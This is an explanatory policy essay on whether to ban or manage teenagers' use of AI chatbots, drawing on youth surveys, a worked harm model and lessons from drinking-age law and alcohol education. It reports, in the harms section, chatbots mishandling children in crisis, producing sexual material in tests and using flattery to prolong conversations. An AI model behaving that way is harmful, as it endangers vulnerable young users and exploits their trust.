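# Prohibition versus harm reduction in governing young people's use of AI assistants

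## What teenagers do with AI assistants and what the two approaches propose

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and helps with tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or Replika, is designed or marketed for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Most American teenagers now use chatbots, so parents, schools, companies and legislatures have to decide whether to keep teenagers away from them (prohibition) or accept that some use will continue and try to make it less harmful (harm reduction).

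A 14-year-old might use ChatGPT for homework on most school nights and occasionally ask it about something personal, such as a friend who has stopped speaking to her. She is old enough under OpenAI's rules, which set the minimum age at 13, while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sets it at 18, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). If her parents take ChatGPT away, she loses the algebra help along with the personal advice, and she may switch to another chatbot on a friend's phone. If they let her keep using it, she may bring it a problem that it handles badly. Her school, OpenAI and her state legislature face similar choices.

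### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that takes no policy positions. In the survey, 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so every day. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 59%, compared with 23% for Gemini and 9% for Character.AI. Among those aged 13 and 14, 57% used a chatbot and 24% did so daily, so the girl in the example is not unusual.

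Much of this use is for schoolwork and looking things up. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of teenagers in the same survey had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

Later surveys give higher totals. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. About 71% of those aged 13 to 15 had used a chatbot, as had 58% of those aged 9 to 12, who are below the minimum age for most popular products. The group's newest survey, summarised in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that 77% of teenagers use AI in their free time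 and 47% use AI at least weekly. The gap between that 77% and Pew's 64% does not measure a year's growth, because the questions differ.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports by far the highest figure, from a survey by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, in which 90% of some 5,500 students had used a chatbot. But the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so they may not be representative of students nationwide.

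### Why one survey has 72% using companions and another 9%

Published figures diverge most on companion chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions at least once. A few months later, Pew's figure for Character.AI was 9%. These figures can both be right, because the first covers AI companions in general and the second covers only one product.

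The full study behind the 72% figure, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), described companions to its 1,060 respondents, aged 13 to 17, as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Robb and Mann gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and said the term could include ChatGPT or Claude when someone used them as companions. They told respondents to leave out homework helpers, but a teenager who had once talked over a bad day with ChatGPT could still fairly answer yes. Faverio and Sidoti asked about six named products, and Character.AI was the only companion chatbot among them, so their 9% figure would not include a teenager who used only Replika.

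So 9% is a low count of companion chatbot users, and 72% mostly measures how many teenagers have ever treated any chatbot as something to talk to. Far fewer described companionship when Robb and Mann asked how they used or viewed companions. Of all respondents, 46% called them a tool or program, 9% called them a friend or best friend, and 8% mentioned romantic or flirtatious use. Another 12% used them for emotional or mental health support, the same share Pew found for emotional support or advice from any chatbot.

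That agreement disappears when the survey questions are worded differently. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 19% said they had. Common Sense Media asked about "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which covers much more of ordinary life. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports use of AI while sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, which could include a student worrying about a chemistry test.

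| Survey | Respondents | Use in question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17, spring 2025 | Companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, 12–21, November 2025 | Mental health advice | 19% |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users, 9–17, March 2026 | Feelings or personal problems | 37% of users, about 32% of all respondents |
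| The Jed Foundation | Students in 21 enrolled schools and districts, 2025–26 | Any use when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

The girl who asks about her friend would probably count in the last two rows and perhaps not in the first. The lower figures better indicate how many teenagers rely on a chatbot for support, and the higher ones how many would notice if a rule cut off all personal conversation. The share seeking mental health advice seems to be growing. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that RAND, the research organisation where McBain works, had put it at 13.1% a year earlier.

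### The harms, and how good the evidence is

The most serious harm is a bad response to a child in crisis, and the evidence for it is mainly case reports. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites more than 50 cases of psychological crisis that The New York Times linked to chatbot use within a year, and five wrongful-death lawsuits that OpenAI faced as of November 2025. Robb and Mann describe the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a companion chatbot. Such cases justify examining the products closely, but they don't show how common the harm is, and a lawsuit gives only one side's account. Researchers have also sent chatbots simulated crisis messages, but these tests assess only the replies and can't show what happens to a child who receives them.

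In the Jed Foundation's survey, students who used AI while in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Some of those thoughts and attempts may well have come before the students used AI. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their mental health worse.

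The evidence on sexual content comes from product tests and children's own reports. In 2025, Common Sense Media's testers easily got Character.AI, Nomi and Replika to produce sexual material, but the tests did not measure how often teenagers encountered it. In the group's 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. The question was not limited to sexual material, so the share who saw any is unknown. Only a third of the children who reported such an experience told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

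There is plenty of survey data on emotional dependence, but all of it is correlational. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Among daily users, 42% said a month without AI would be hard. One in four of those who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. The researchers say a single survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonely, lonely children use more AI, or something else causes both. "Dependence" may also be too strong a word for some of this, since many adults would find a month without a search engine hard. Few teenagers seem to have replaced people with AI companions. Robb and Mann found that 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent less.

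Lost learning is the easiest of these harms to test by experiment, because researchers can assign some students to work with a chatbot and others without one, as they have done. The surveys only indicate who might be at risk. One in ten teenagers told Pew that they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, rising to one in five in households with incomes under $30,000. Common Sense Media found that 56% of children who struggle to focus on assignments use AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children. Those who struggle to focus may be the ones who most need both the practice and the help.

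Loss of privacy needs a different kind of proof because much of it occurs through the terms users accept. Robb and Mann note that Character.AI's terms of June 2025 gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and commercialise what users wrote. Among teenage users of AI companions, 24% said they had shared personal information such as a real name, a location or a secret. This is evidence of exposure, but the surveys do not measure whether anyone has been harmed as a result.

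JCOTS recommends legislation even though it finds little evidence so far that chatbot design causes emotional harm across a whole population. It argues that the worst cases are severe, that companies have not shown enough commitment to safety on their own, and that lawmakers who waited for better science on social media waited too long. These reasons do not settle whether the law should be a ban.

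### What a ban would cost

A ban also removes any benefits of AI assistants, though the evidence for those benefits is no stronger than the evidence for harm. Most of it consists of teenagers' own reports that the assistants are useful. About half of all teenagers told Pew that chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for completing schoolwork, and 3% said they had been of little or no help. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only teenagers who already used chatbots. Of the Americans, 61% said AI helped them understand material more deeply, but students can feel this and still do worse in an exam.

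The same caution applies to personal advice. McBain and colleagues report that 91.7% of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots rated it somewhat or very helpful, but they did not measure recovery. Surgo Health, a research company that studied young people's use of AI during mental health struggles, found that short-term relief was common but that neutral or negative experiences were more frequent when young people used AI in place of care rather than alongside it.

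A ban would remove one way for children to find other help. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support. That share is low if one expects every such conversation to end in a referral, but a ban would reduce it to zero. Children may also have questions they don't want to ask a parent. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on a survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, in which 26%, apparently of chatbot users, had sought information or advice about puberty or sexual health. It is not known how many of them would otherwise have asked an adult, used a search engine or asked nobody, and the harm a ban would do depends heavily on this.

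### From a total ban to open use

Prohibition is a rule meant to stop a group from using a product at all, whether a family, a school, a company or a state sets it. Harm reduction accepts some continued use and tries to make that use safer. The idea comes from drug policy in the 1980s, when health workers in cities such as Amsterdam and Liverpool began giving clean needles to people who injected drugs, to slow the spread of hepatitis and HIV. People did not have to stop using drugs to get this help.

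Few real rules for teenagers and chatbots are purely one or the other. Five common types run from the strictest to the loosest:

| Rule | What it means for the 14-year-old | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | No chatbot, for homework or anything else | Parents at home; a school on its premises, network and devices; a state by law |
| Age gate | ChatGPT is open to her if the limit is 13, closed if it is 16 | The company in its terms; a state by law |
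| Feature restriction | She keeps the homework help, but the chatbot will not do romantic role-play | The company, by choice or because a law requires it; parents where the company offers settings |
| Supervised use | She uses it on agreed conditions, and a parent or teacher can see some of what she does | Parents and schools, often with tools from the company |
| Open use with education | She uses it freely and learns about errors, privacy and when to go to a person | Parents and schools; a state through the curriculum |

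An age gate bans everyone below a set age and places no restriction on anyone above it, so its place in the order depends on the age chosen. An organization can also combine types. Common Sense Media wants no one under 18 to use companion chatbots and has backed legislation to ban them for minors, but for AI more broadly it recommends safer products and more conversation between adults and children. Character.AI moved from one type to another when it stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025.

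Treating companions more strictly than assistants makes sense if the danger lies in products that companies build for attachment. JCOTS rejects the distinction as a basis for policy because, in its view, the risks come from the underlying language models and from design features such as flattery and prolonging conversations, which assistants can also have. The 14-year-old's case supports this view, since a ban on companion chatbots would not affect her personal conversations with ChatGPT. The distinction can still be useful, because a ban on products sold for romance would not take away her help with algebra, as a ban on assistants would.

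Who imposes a rule matters as much as how strict it is, because each party controls only part of what a teenager does. A school can block ChatGPT on its own computers, but Common Sense Media found that 83% of AI users aged 13 to 15 use AI on a personal device. Parents can take that device away or set conditions on its use if they know their teenager is using AI. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did and 28% were not sure. Parents are probably least aware of chatbot use for personal advice. Only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, and McBain and colleagues found that 63% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from one had told nobody.

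## How to tell whether a rule reduces harm or only moves it

Because adults see so little of what teenagers do with chatbots, a fall in the use they can see is weak evidence that a rule has worked. If the 14-year-old's parents ban ChatGPT and it disappears from the family laptop, she may have stopped using chatbots, switched to one with weaker safeguards, or carried on at a friend's house. Judging the ban takes five steps:

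1. Name the harm. A bad reply to a child in crisis and a lower mark in algebra need different measurements, and a rule can improve one while making the other worse.
2. State what would happen without the rule. Chatbot use is growing, so last year's total is the wrong baseline.
3. Estimate where the users go: how many stop, how many switch and how many carry on.
4. Compare total harm with the rule and without it, wherever the harm occurs.
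5. Count the benefits people lose, including people whom the product was never going to hurt.

The fourth step comes from research on drugs and tobacco. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy, uses a formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter: total harm equals the harm per use, times the amount each person uses, times the number of users. A ban is meant to reduce the number of users, a time limit is meant to reduce the amount each person uses, and a safer product is meant to reduce the harm per use. But these factors affect each other, since a product that seems safer may attract more users. So theory alone can't usually show which policy causes the least harm, and according to the chapter, a policy aimed only at abstinence may sometimes be best.

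### Displacement, circumvention and concealment

If the girl switches from ChatGPT to a different chatbot, that is displacement. If she gets around her parents' rule and keeps using ChatGPT, that is circumvention. Concealment means her parents no longer know about her use, and it can accompany either one. If they know she still uses ChatGPT at a friend's house, she has circumvented the rule without concealing her use, and they can still ask what she uses it for.

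Displacement can also be an improvement. A student who switches from a chatbot to a teacher, or to a chatbot with better safeguards, may well be safer. A measure that reduces one problem can also worsen another. If OpenAI made its age limit much harder to get around, fewer teenagers would get around it, but some of those it shut out would look for a company with looser checks.

### A worked comparison

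All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 teenage users of an AI assistant come to harm in a year, and call this rate h0. After a ban, a share q of them stops. A share s moves to a substitute with a harm rate of h1, and a share c continues unseen at a rate of h2. If stopping is harmless, the ban reduces harm only when

s × h1 + c × h2 < h0

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, a ban leads 500 to stop, 200 to move to a substitute and 300 to continue. The substitute has weaker safeguards, so h1, the harm rate among those who move, is 30 per 1,000, while h2, the rate among those who continue, is 12 per 1,000. Those who move suffer 6 harms and those who continue suffer 3.6. Although half the users quit, the ban cuts total harm by only 4%, from 10 to 9.6. If 250 users move and only 450 stop, the total is 11.1, which is worse than having no ban. With 300 continuing,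 the ban breaks even when about 21% of users move.

A different rule might let teenagers keep the assistant but make it safer. Use might then rise by 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100 users, perhaps because parents feel reassured. If harm per user also falls by 30%, from 10 to 7 per 1,000, total harms fall from 10 to 7.7. With that rise in use, the rule reduces total harm as long as it cuts harm per user by more than about 9% (1 − 1/1.1).

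| Invented case, starting from 1,000 users | Stop | Move | Continue | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Ban | 500 | 200 | 300 unseen | 9.6 |
| Ban, with more displacement | 450 | 250 | 300 unseen | 11.1 |
| Safer-use rule | 0 | 0 | 1,000, plus 100 new users | 7.7 |

Different figures could easily favour the ban. If the substitute were no more dangerous than the original, so that h1 was also 10, the ban would leave only 5.6 people harmed, fewer than under the safer-use rule. Much of the disagreement about bans is about how dangerous the substitute is (h1).

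The rate h2 can exceed h0 even if secrecy makes nobody's use more dangerous, because the people who ignore a ban may already have been at higher risk. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 users have a harm rate of 2 per 1,000 and the other 100 have a rate of 82 per 1,000, which again makes 10 harms. If the 500 who quit all come from the low-risk group, their quitting prevents one harm. Something like this may have happened with seat belt laws. The National Academies' chapter cites research suggesting that unsafe drivers were the least likely to respond to them.

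The fifth step can also reverse the result. The first ban prevents 0.4 harms for every 500 teenagers who stop using the assistant, or one harm for every 1,250. That may be worthwhile if the harm is a death, but surely isn't if it is a wrong answer in algebra. Stopping may also cause harm. If it hurts just 1 in 1,000 of those who stop, that adds 0.5 harms and raises the total to 10.1.

A safer-use rule can also fail if people respond to the added safety by taking more risks. The best-studied case is cars. An early study found that drivers of safer cars took enough extra risks to cancel out the benefit. According to the National Academies, most later research found that drivers did speed more, but deaths and injuries still fell. Researchers found no such response to safety measures that drivers don't notice or that matter only after a crash. If that carries over to chatbots, a better reply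 to a child in crisis should attract few new users, while a heavily advertised teen version might attract many.

### What nobody has measured for AI

Nobody has measured any of the three harm rates for AI assistants, or the shares of teenagers who would stop, move or continue after a ban. Nobody has measured how much a safer-use rule would raise use or cut harm per user, either. Tests with simulated crisis messages can at most suggest whether a substitute is more dangerous than the assistant it replaces.

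The little direct evidence concerns companion chatbots and shows only that some teenagers stop using them and some continue. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts by users of a Character.AI forum who gave their age as 13 to 17. Restrictive changes to the platform were a common reason for quitting. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age limits as weakly enforced and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still gain access. Neither paper reports what share of teenagers stop or continue, and people who post in a forum about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users.

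Britain may produce better evidence when it evaluates two measures the government announced in June 2026, a social media ban for under-16s and a minimum age of 18 for romantic companion chatbots. Researchers quoted in the University of Oxford's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children* (2026) want the planned evaluation to show whether the measures help, harm or do neither, and for whom. Counting only closed accounts would miss most of the evidence needed to compare prohibition with harm reduction.

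### The case for prohibition

Because so little has been measured, the argument for a ban rests on how to act under uncertainty. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, argues in After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* that people should presume technologies that radically alter childhood are harmful until someone shows they are safe. His 2026 TED talk, *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, puts the burden of proof on the companies, as is done for makers of other potentially dangerous products. His firmest demand about AI is that children have no artificial friends, therapists or partners. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* also treats companions like medical products, which regulators can keep off the market.

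But a ban is untested too. *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth*, a review supervised by the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers, points out that experiments on restricting social media have left out the young people the bans would cover. The lawyer Paloma Llaneza replies, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, that the review's researchers have ties to the industry and that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee. Those ties are a reason to check the claim, but they don't change who took part in the experiments.

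A better argument for Haidt's side is that wrongly delaying access is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. A teenager who starts using chatbots two years late can catch up, and Haidt says the tools are so easy to use that nobody needs a head start. This argument works for job skills but is weaker for a student who needs help with algebra this year. Precaution can also take forms other than a ban. The precautionary measures JCOTS recommends include rules on design features and a review of what any new law achieves.

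Another premise is that children cannot properly consent to the risks. Hillman, in *What We Get Wrong About Children and Social Media*, compares access to social media with driving, drinking and pornography, which the law withholds from children because the power and the risks are so unequal. Haidt adds that the brain is still rewiring itself during puberty. Madeline Reinecke, a psychologist at Oxford, objects that under the British government's plan, a 16-year-old could consent to sex and to medical treatment but could not have a simulated romance with a chatbot. Hillman's side can reply that companies don't design medical appointments to keep patients coming back, and that what a 16-year-old can handle shows little about what a 13-year-old can. Still, the comparison with driving partly supports Reinecke, because teenagers learn to drive with an adult beside them, which is closer to supervised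 use than to a ban.

The premise with the best experimental support is that only a rule covering everyone can remove peer pressure. When only one family bans a product, its child is the only one in the class without it, so a parent may allow something that most parents would prefer nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students to test whether users themselves would prefer that nobody had TikTok or Instagram.

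The researchers first asked TikTok users how much money they would need to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. A computer would draw a random offer, and a selected student would be paid that amount to quit only if they had been willing to accept less, so exaggerating gained them nothing. On average, they wanted $55. This fell to $39 when the researchers said they would also ask the other participating students at the university to leave in return for payment. Then the researchers let students choose whether to switch off the accounts of all participating students, including their own. On average, TikTok users were willing to pay $24 for this, and 60% would have paid something. For Instagram, the average was $6 and the share was 46%.

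Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it while others do. Abstaining while others use it would leave that user another $55 worse off, or about $79 in total, so people keep using an app that they would pay to abolish. Students most often gave fear of missing out as the reason. In a similar experiment with map apps, students wanted everyone to keep the apps, so a general dislike of phones doesn't explain the result.

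The students had an average age of 21, and only 57% of the TikTok users agreed to take part, so those who disliked the app may be over-represented. The researchers also told the students to expect 90% of their peers to comply. A ban that many people ignore could leave out those who obey while their friends keep using the app, which is the opposite of what these students wanted. Australia's under-16 limit, in force since December 2025, tests whether a national rule can change what is normal among friends.

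The experiment did not include chatbots, and the trap may be weaker there because it depends on other people's use making life worse for those who abstain. A student isn't left out when a classmate talks privately with ChatGPT. But if half the class hands in essays improved by a chatbot, a student who wrote hers alone may get a lower mark. That supports a shared rule for graded work more than a ban on personal use. Even for social media, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) say in *Product market traps in social media* that their findings particularly strengthen the case for regulating features that penalise people for staying away.

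### The case for harm reduction

Odgers, who is among the best-known opponents of bans, argues first that teenagers will keep using what is banned. "Teenagers are just too clever for bans," she says in UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone*. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she also predicts that social media bans will push children into less regulated parts of the internet while relieving the platforms of responsibility. Platformer objects that she says too little about the direct harms in which those platforms are involved.

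Odgers may also overestimate how many children will get around the rules. British ministers decided in July 2026 not to restrict VPNs, saying that children do not widely use them to bypass online protections, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). A ban can also reduce harm even if many teenagers evade it, as the worked example shows. Her prediction about displacement is the stronger part of her case, and it may apply to chatbots even more than to social media, because teenagers who leave Instagram have to find somewhere their friends will go too, but they can switch chatbots on their own.

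The next argument is that secrecy keeps children from getting help. In CORDIS's *Are social media bans the best solution*, Sandra Cortesi and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich argue that young people who feel monitored or excluded hide their problems from adults. *Social media is not a poison* (Lundie, 2026) similarly argues that teachers may find it harder to discuss harms honestly with pupils once the activity is forbidden. Both sources are about social media.

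For chatbots, the obvious objection is that most young people who ask them for mental health advice already tell nobody, even without a national ban. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts from parenting and teenage forums on Reddit, reports that some parents worry a child with ChatGPT will confide in it instead of them. So permission does not guarantee that a child will talk. Defenders of harm reduction can answer that a ban adds another reason for silence, because a child who reports a frightening conversation must also admit to breaking a rule. Parents could remove that reason by promising not to punish a child who asks for help, even if they keep the ban. It is unknown whether such a promise works for chatbots.

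Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, puts more weight on rights and lost opportunities. LSE's *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026) reports a survey of 29,169 Europeans aged 9 to 16, in which 45% said age limits on social media would not make them feel any safer online and 47% said limits would take away their responsibility to decide. Livingstone accepts that children's opportunities online often come with risks, but wants regulators to make services respect all of children's rights. Similar evidence on AI is limited. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users of companion chatbots supported blocking sexual material for minors but objected to also losing comfort and creative play. One wrote that an app had helped with their mental health until its age limit shut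 them out.

Children's wish to keep a product doesn't prove that it is good for them. In the TikTok experiment, most students would have refused to give up the app alone, yet many would have paid for everyone to lose it. A survey that asks children about their own freedom may pick up only the first preference. Surveys about chatbots could usefully ask teenagers both whether they would stop alone and whether they would want everyone to stop. Even if many wanted everyone to stop, a ban would need to provide other help for those who rely on a chatbot for support they can't get elsewhere.

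Opponents of bans disagree about what to do instead. Reinecke wants the government to prioritise restrictions on human-like and engagement-maximising design in AI systems used by under-16s, whether or not romance is involved. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, favours parental controls and an optional setting that tells apps the user is a child. It advises against legal time limits and blaming sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. The parents of the 14-year-old could use Ambrose's controls only if they knew about her chatbot and set the controls up, whereas Reinecke's restrictions would not depend on her parents.

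## What bans and harm reduction achieved for alcohol, drugs, vaping and sex education

Because so little is known about restricting chatbots, governments argue from older bans. On 1 August 2026 Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Australian government, had to explain on television why more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the country's under-16 limit began. "We don't get 100 per cent compliance out of minimum drinking age laws," he replied in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Alex Thomas, Weekend First Edition, Sky News* (2026), but he said those laws are still worth having. He made the same argument about laws against murder in a September interview, also published by the Australian Treasury (2026).

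Leigh's example is a good one, because the drinking age has done much good even though many people broke it. But drinking-age laws reduced drinking, whereas the Australian regulator found that children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often in March as before the limit, according to *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026). Leigh's comparison can't show that a law works if use stays the same.

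### What the drinking age did

Between 1970 and 1976, 30 American states lowered their drinking age, creating something close to an experiment. Crashes among young people appeared to rise, and some states raised the age again. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21, and by 1988 every state had complied.

Wagenaar and Toomey (2002), in *Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws*, gathered 241 analyses of these and similar changes, published from 1960 to 1999. They rated an analysis as higher quality if it measured outcomes more than once, had a comparison group and used a proper sample or a full count. The 135 that passed divide as follows:

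| Outcome | Higher-quality analyses | Higher age, significantly less | Higher age, significantly more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumption | 33 | 11 | 1 |
| Traffic crashes | 79 | 46 | 0 |
| Other problems, such as injuries and crime | 23 | 8 | 0 |

The remaining analyses found no significant effect either way. A tally like this shows the direction of an effect but little about its size, and small studies often miss real effects. Public Health Law Research's *Setting minimum legal drinking age 21 years* cites a separate review in which alcohol-related crashes fell by a median of 17% when states raised the drinking age and rose by 8% when they lowered it. Wagenaar and Toomey quote a government estimate that the drinking age of 21 prevented 846 deaths in 1997.

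All this happened even though most teenagers kept drinking. The share of high-school seniors who had drunk alcohol in the past year fell from 88% in 1980 to 75% in 1997, according to *Preventing Impaired Driving*. The share who had recently taken five or more drinks on one occasion fell from 41% to 31%. Some of that decline may have had causes other than the law. When researchers sent young-looking buyers into shops and bars, between 44% and 97% of the outlets sold them alcohol without asking for identification. Wagenaar and Toomey conclude that the law achieved its benefits with very little enforcement, and that more enforcement would help because checks on sellers typically cut sales to minors by at least half.

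Comparisons between states leave room for doubt because states that raise the drinking age may differ from the others in other ways. Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design, comparing Americans just under 21 with those just over it. The two groups should be almost identical except that the older one can buy alcohol legally. If deaths follow a smooth trend up to the 21st birthday and then jump, legal access to alcohol is the most likely reason.

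Carpenter and Dobkin found that drinking days rose by 21% and the death rate by 9% at the 21st birthday, when Americans can legally drink. Deaths in motor accidents rose by 14%, suicides by 15%, and deaths from overdoses and other directly alcohol-related causes by 30%. A later study of non-fatal harm, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2017), found 8.4 more hospital admissions and 71.3 more emergency visits per 10,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year).

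The best-known dissent is Miron and Tetelbaum's *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* They first reproduced the usual result, a fall of about 11% in traffic deaths among those aged 18 to 20, which shrank to about 8% when they allowed for miles driven and stricter drink-driving limits. When they examined the states separately, they found that the effect came from states that had raised the age before Congress pressured them to, and even there it lasted little beyond the first year. They also point out that traffic deaths had been falling since 1969, long before most of the changes in the law. An age limit may work better where people wanted it, or those early states may already have been taking other measures against drunk driving. Either way, a legislature that copies another's age limit may not get the same result.

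Miron and Tetelbaum's criticism applies less to the birthday studies, which don't depend on when a state changed its law. They object to those studies because something else may happen at 21, such as starting a job and driving to it. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* raises the same worry but considers it an unlikely explanation for so sharp a jump. Evidence from Canada, where the drinking age is 18 or 19, also counts against that explanation. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman, in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control*, found that the limit there significantly reduces deaths among young men, with much smaller effects among women. It also substantially reduces extreme drinking among men but not among women, which suggests that the law saves lives mainly by preventing extreme drinking.

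If deaths jump at whatever age the law lets people drink, a ban might only postpone them. Miron and Tetelbaum note that American data on deaths around the 21st birthday cannot rule this out. Wagenaar and Toomey cite research in which people who grew up with a drinking age of 21 still drank less in their early twenties, so the delay seems to have had some lasting benefit.

More than 100 American college presidents and other officials have made a harm-reduction argument against the drinking age of 21, saying that it makes drinking more dangerous than it would be if it were legal. Carpenter and Dobkin (2011) addressed this claim in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*. They estimated that lowering the age to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths per 100,000 person-years among those affected, according to a summary in Conversable Economist's *The case against reducing the drinking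 age* (2011). Secret drinking may well be more dangerous for some students, but across the whole age group, the harm from extra drinking under a lower limit would outweigh any gain from making drinking less secret.

They also tried to measure what the ban takes away from people who would have drunk safely. They estimated the expected deaths and injuries per drink and converted them into money, getting about $15 of harm to the drinker and $2.63 to everyone else. Few 19-year-olds would pay that much extra for a beer, so the enjoyment lost to the ban is probably worth less than the harm it prevents. The calculation is rough, but nobody could attempt one for a chatbot, because the harm per conversation is unknown.

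### Lessons in drinking less dangerously

Most school alcohol programmes have aimed only to stop or delay drinking, but the School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project (SHAHRP) aimed to reduce the harm from drinking. It gave 13-year-olds in Perth, Western Australia, eight to ten lessons in one year and a further set the next. Pupils practised making decisions, discussed situations they had suggested themselves and worked out how to avoid trouble. The lessons still presented not drinking as one good way to avoid it.

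McBride, Farringdon and colleagues (2004), in *Harm minimization in school drug education*, followed 2,343 pupils at 14 schools, some of which taught the programme while the others kept their usual alcohol lessons. The harms they counted included fights, sexual harassment, trouble with the police and poorer schoolwork. Compared with the other pupils, those in the programme reported:

| | After 8 months | After 20 months | After 32 months |
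|---|---|---|---|
| Total alcohol drunk | 31.4% less | 31.7% less | Gap closing |
| Likelihood of drinking to risky levels | 25.7% lower | 33.8% lower | 4.2% lower |
| Harm from their own drinking | 32.7% less | 16.7% less | 22.9% less |

By the time shown in the last column, pupils in the programme were taking almost as many risks with alcohol as the comparison group, yet they still reported about a fifth less harm. This is consistent with a fall in harm per use, but pupils who have spent two years discussing alcohol-related harm may also report it differently. About a quarter of the pupils dropped out of the study, and those who left had been the riskier drinkers. One school assigned to the programme chose to join the comparison group instead, although excluding its pupils made little difference to the results. The programme did not reduce the harm pupils suffered from other people's drinking.

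A much larger trial had different results. In *Steps Towards Alcohol Misuse Prevention Programme (STAMPP)*, McKay, Agus and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 105 schools in Northern Ireland and Scotland to an adapted version of the SHAHRP lessons or to ordinary alcohol education. After 33 months, 17% of pupils in the programme had drunk heavily in the past month, compared with 26% of the others. But pupils in the programme reported only 8% fewer harms from drinking, a difference that could be due to chance. McKay and colleagues suggest that harms were rare at that age and that a benefit might appear later. The trial confirms that such lessons can reduce heavy drinking, but does not establish whether they make the remaining drinking safer.

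The trial also invited parents to an evening about setting strict family rules on alcohol. Few came, so the lessons probably produced most of the effect. Still, the people who ran the trial saw harm reduction as compatible with rules, and taught teenagers how to stay safer around alcohol while encouraging parents to forbid it.

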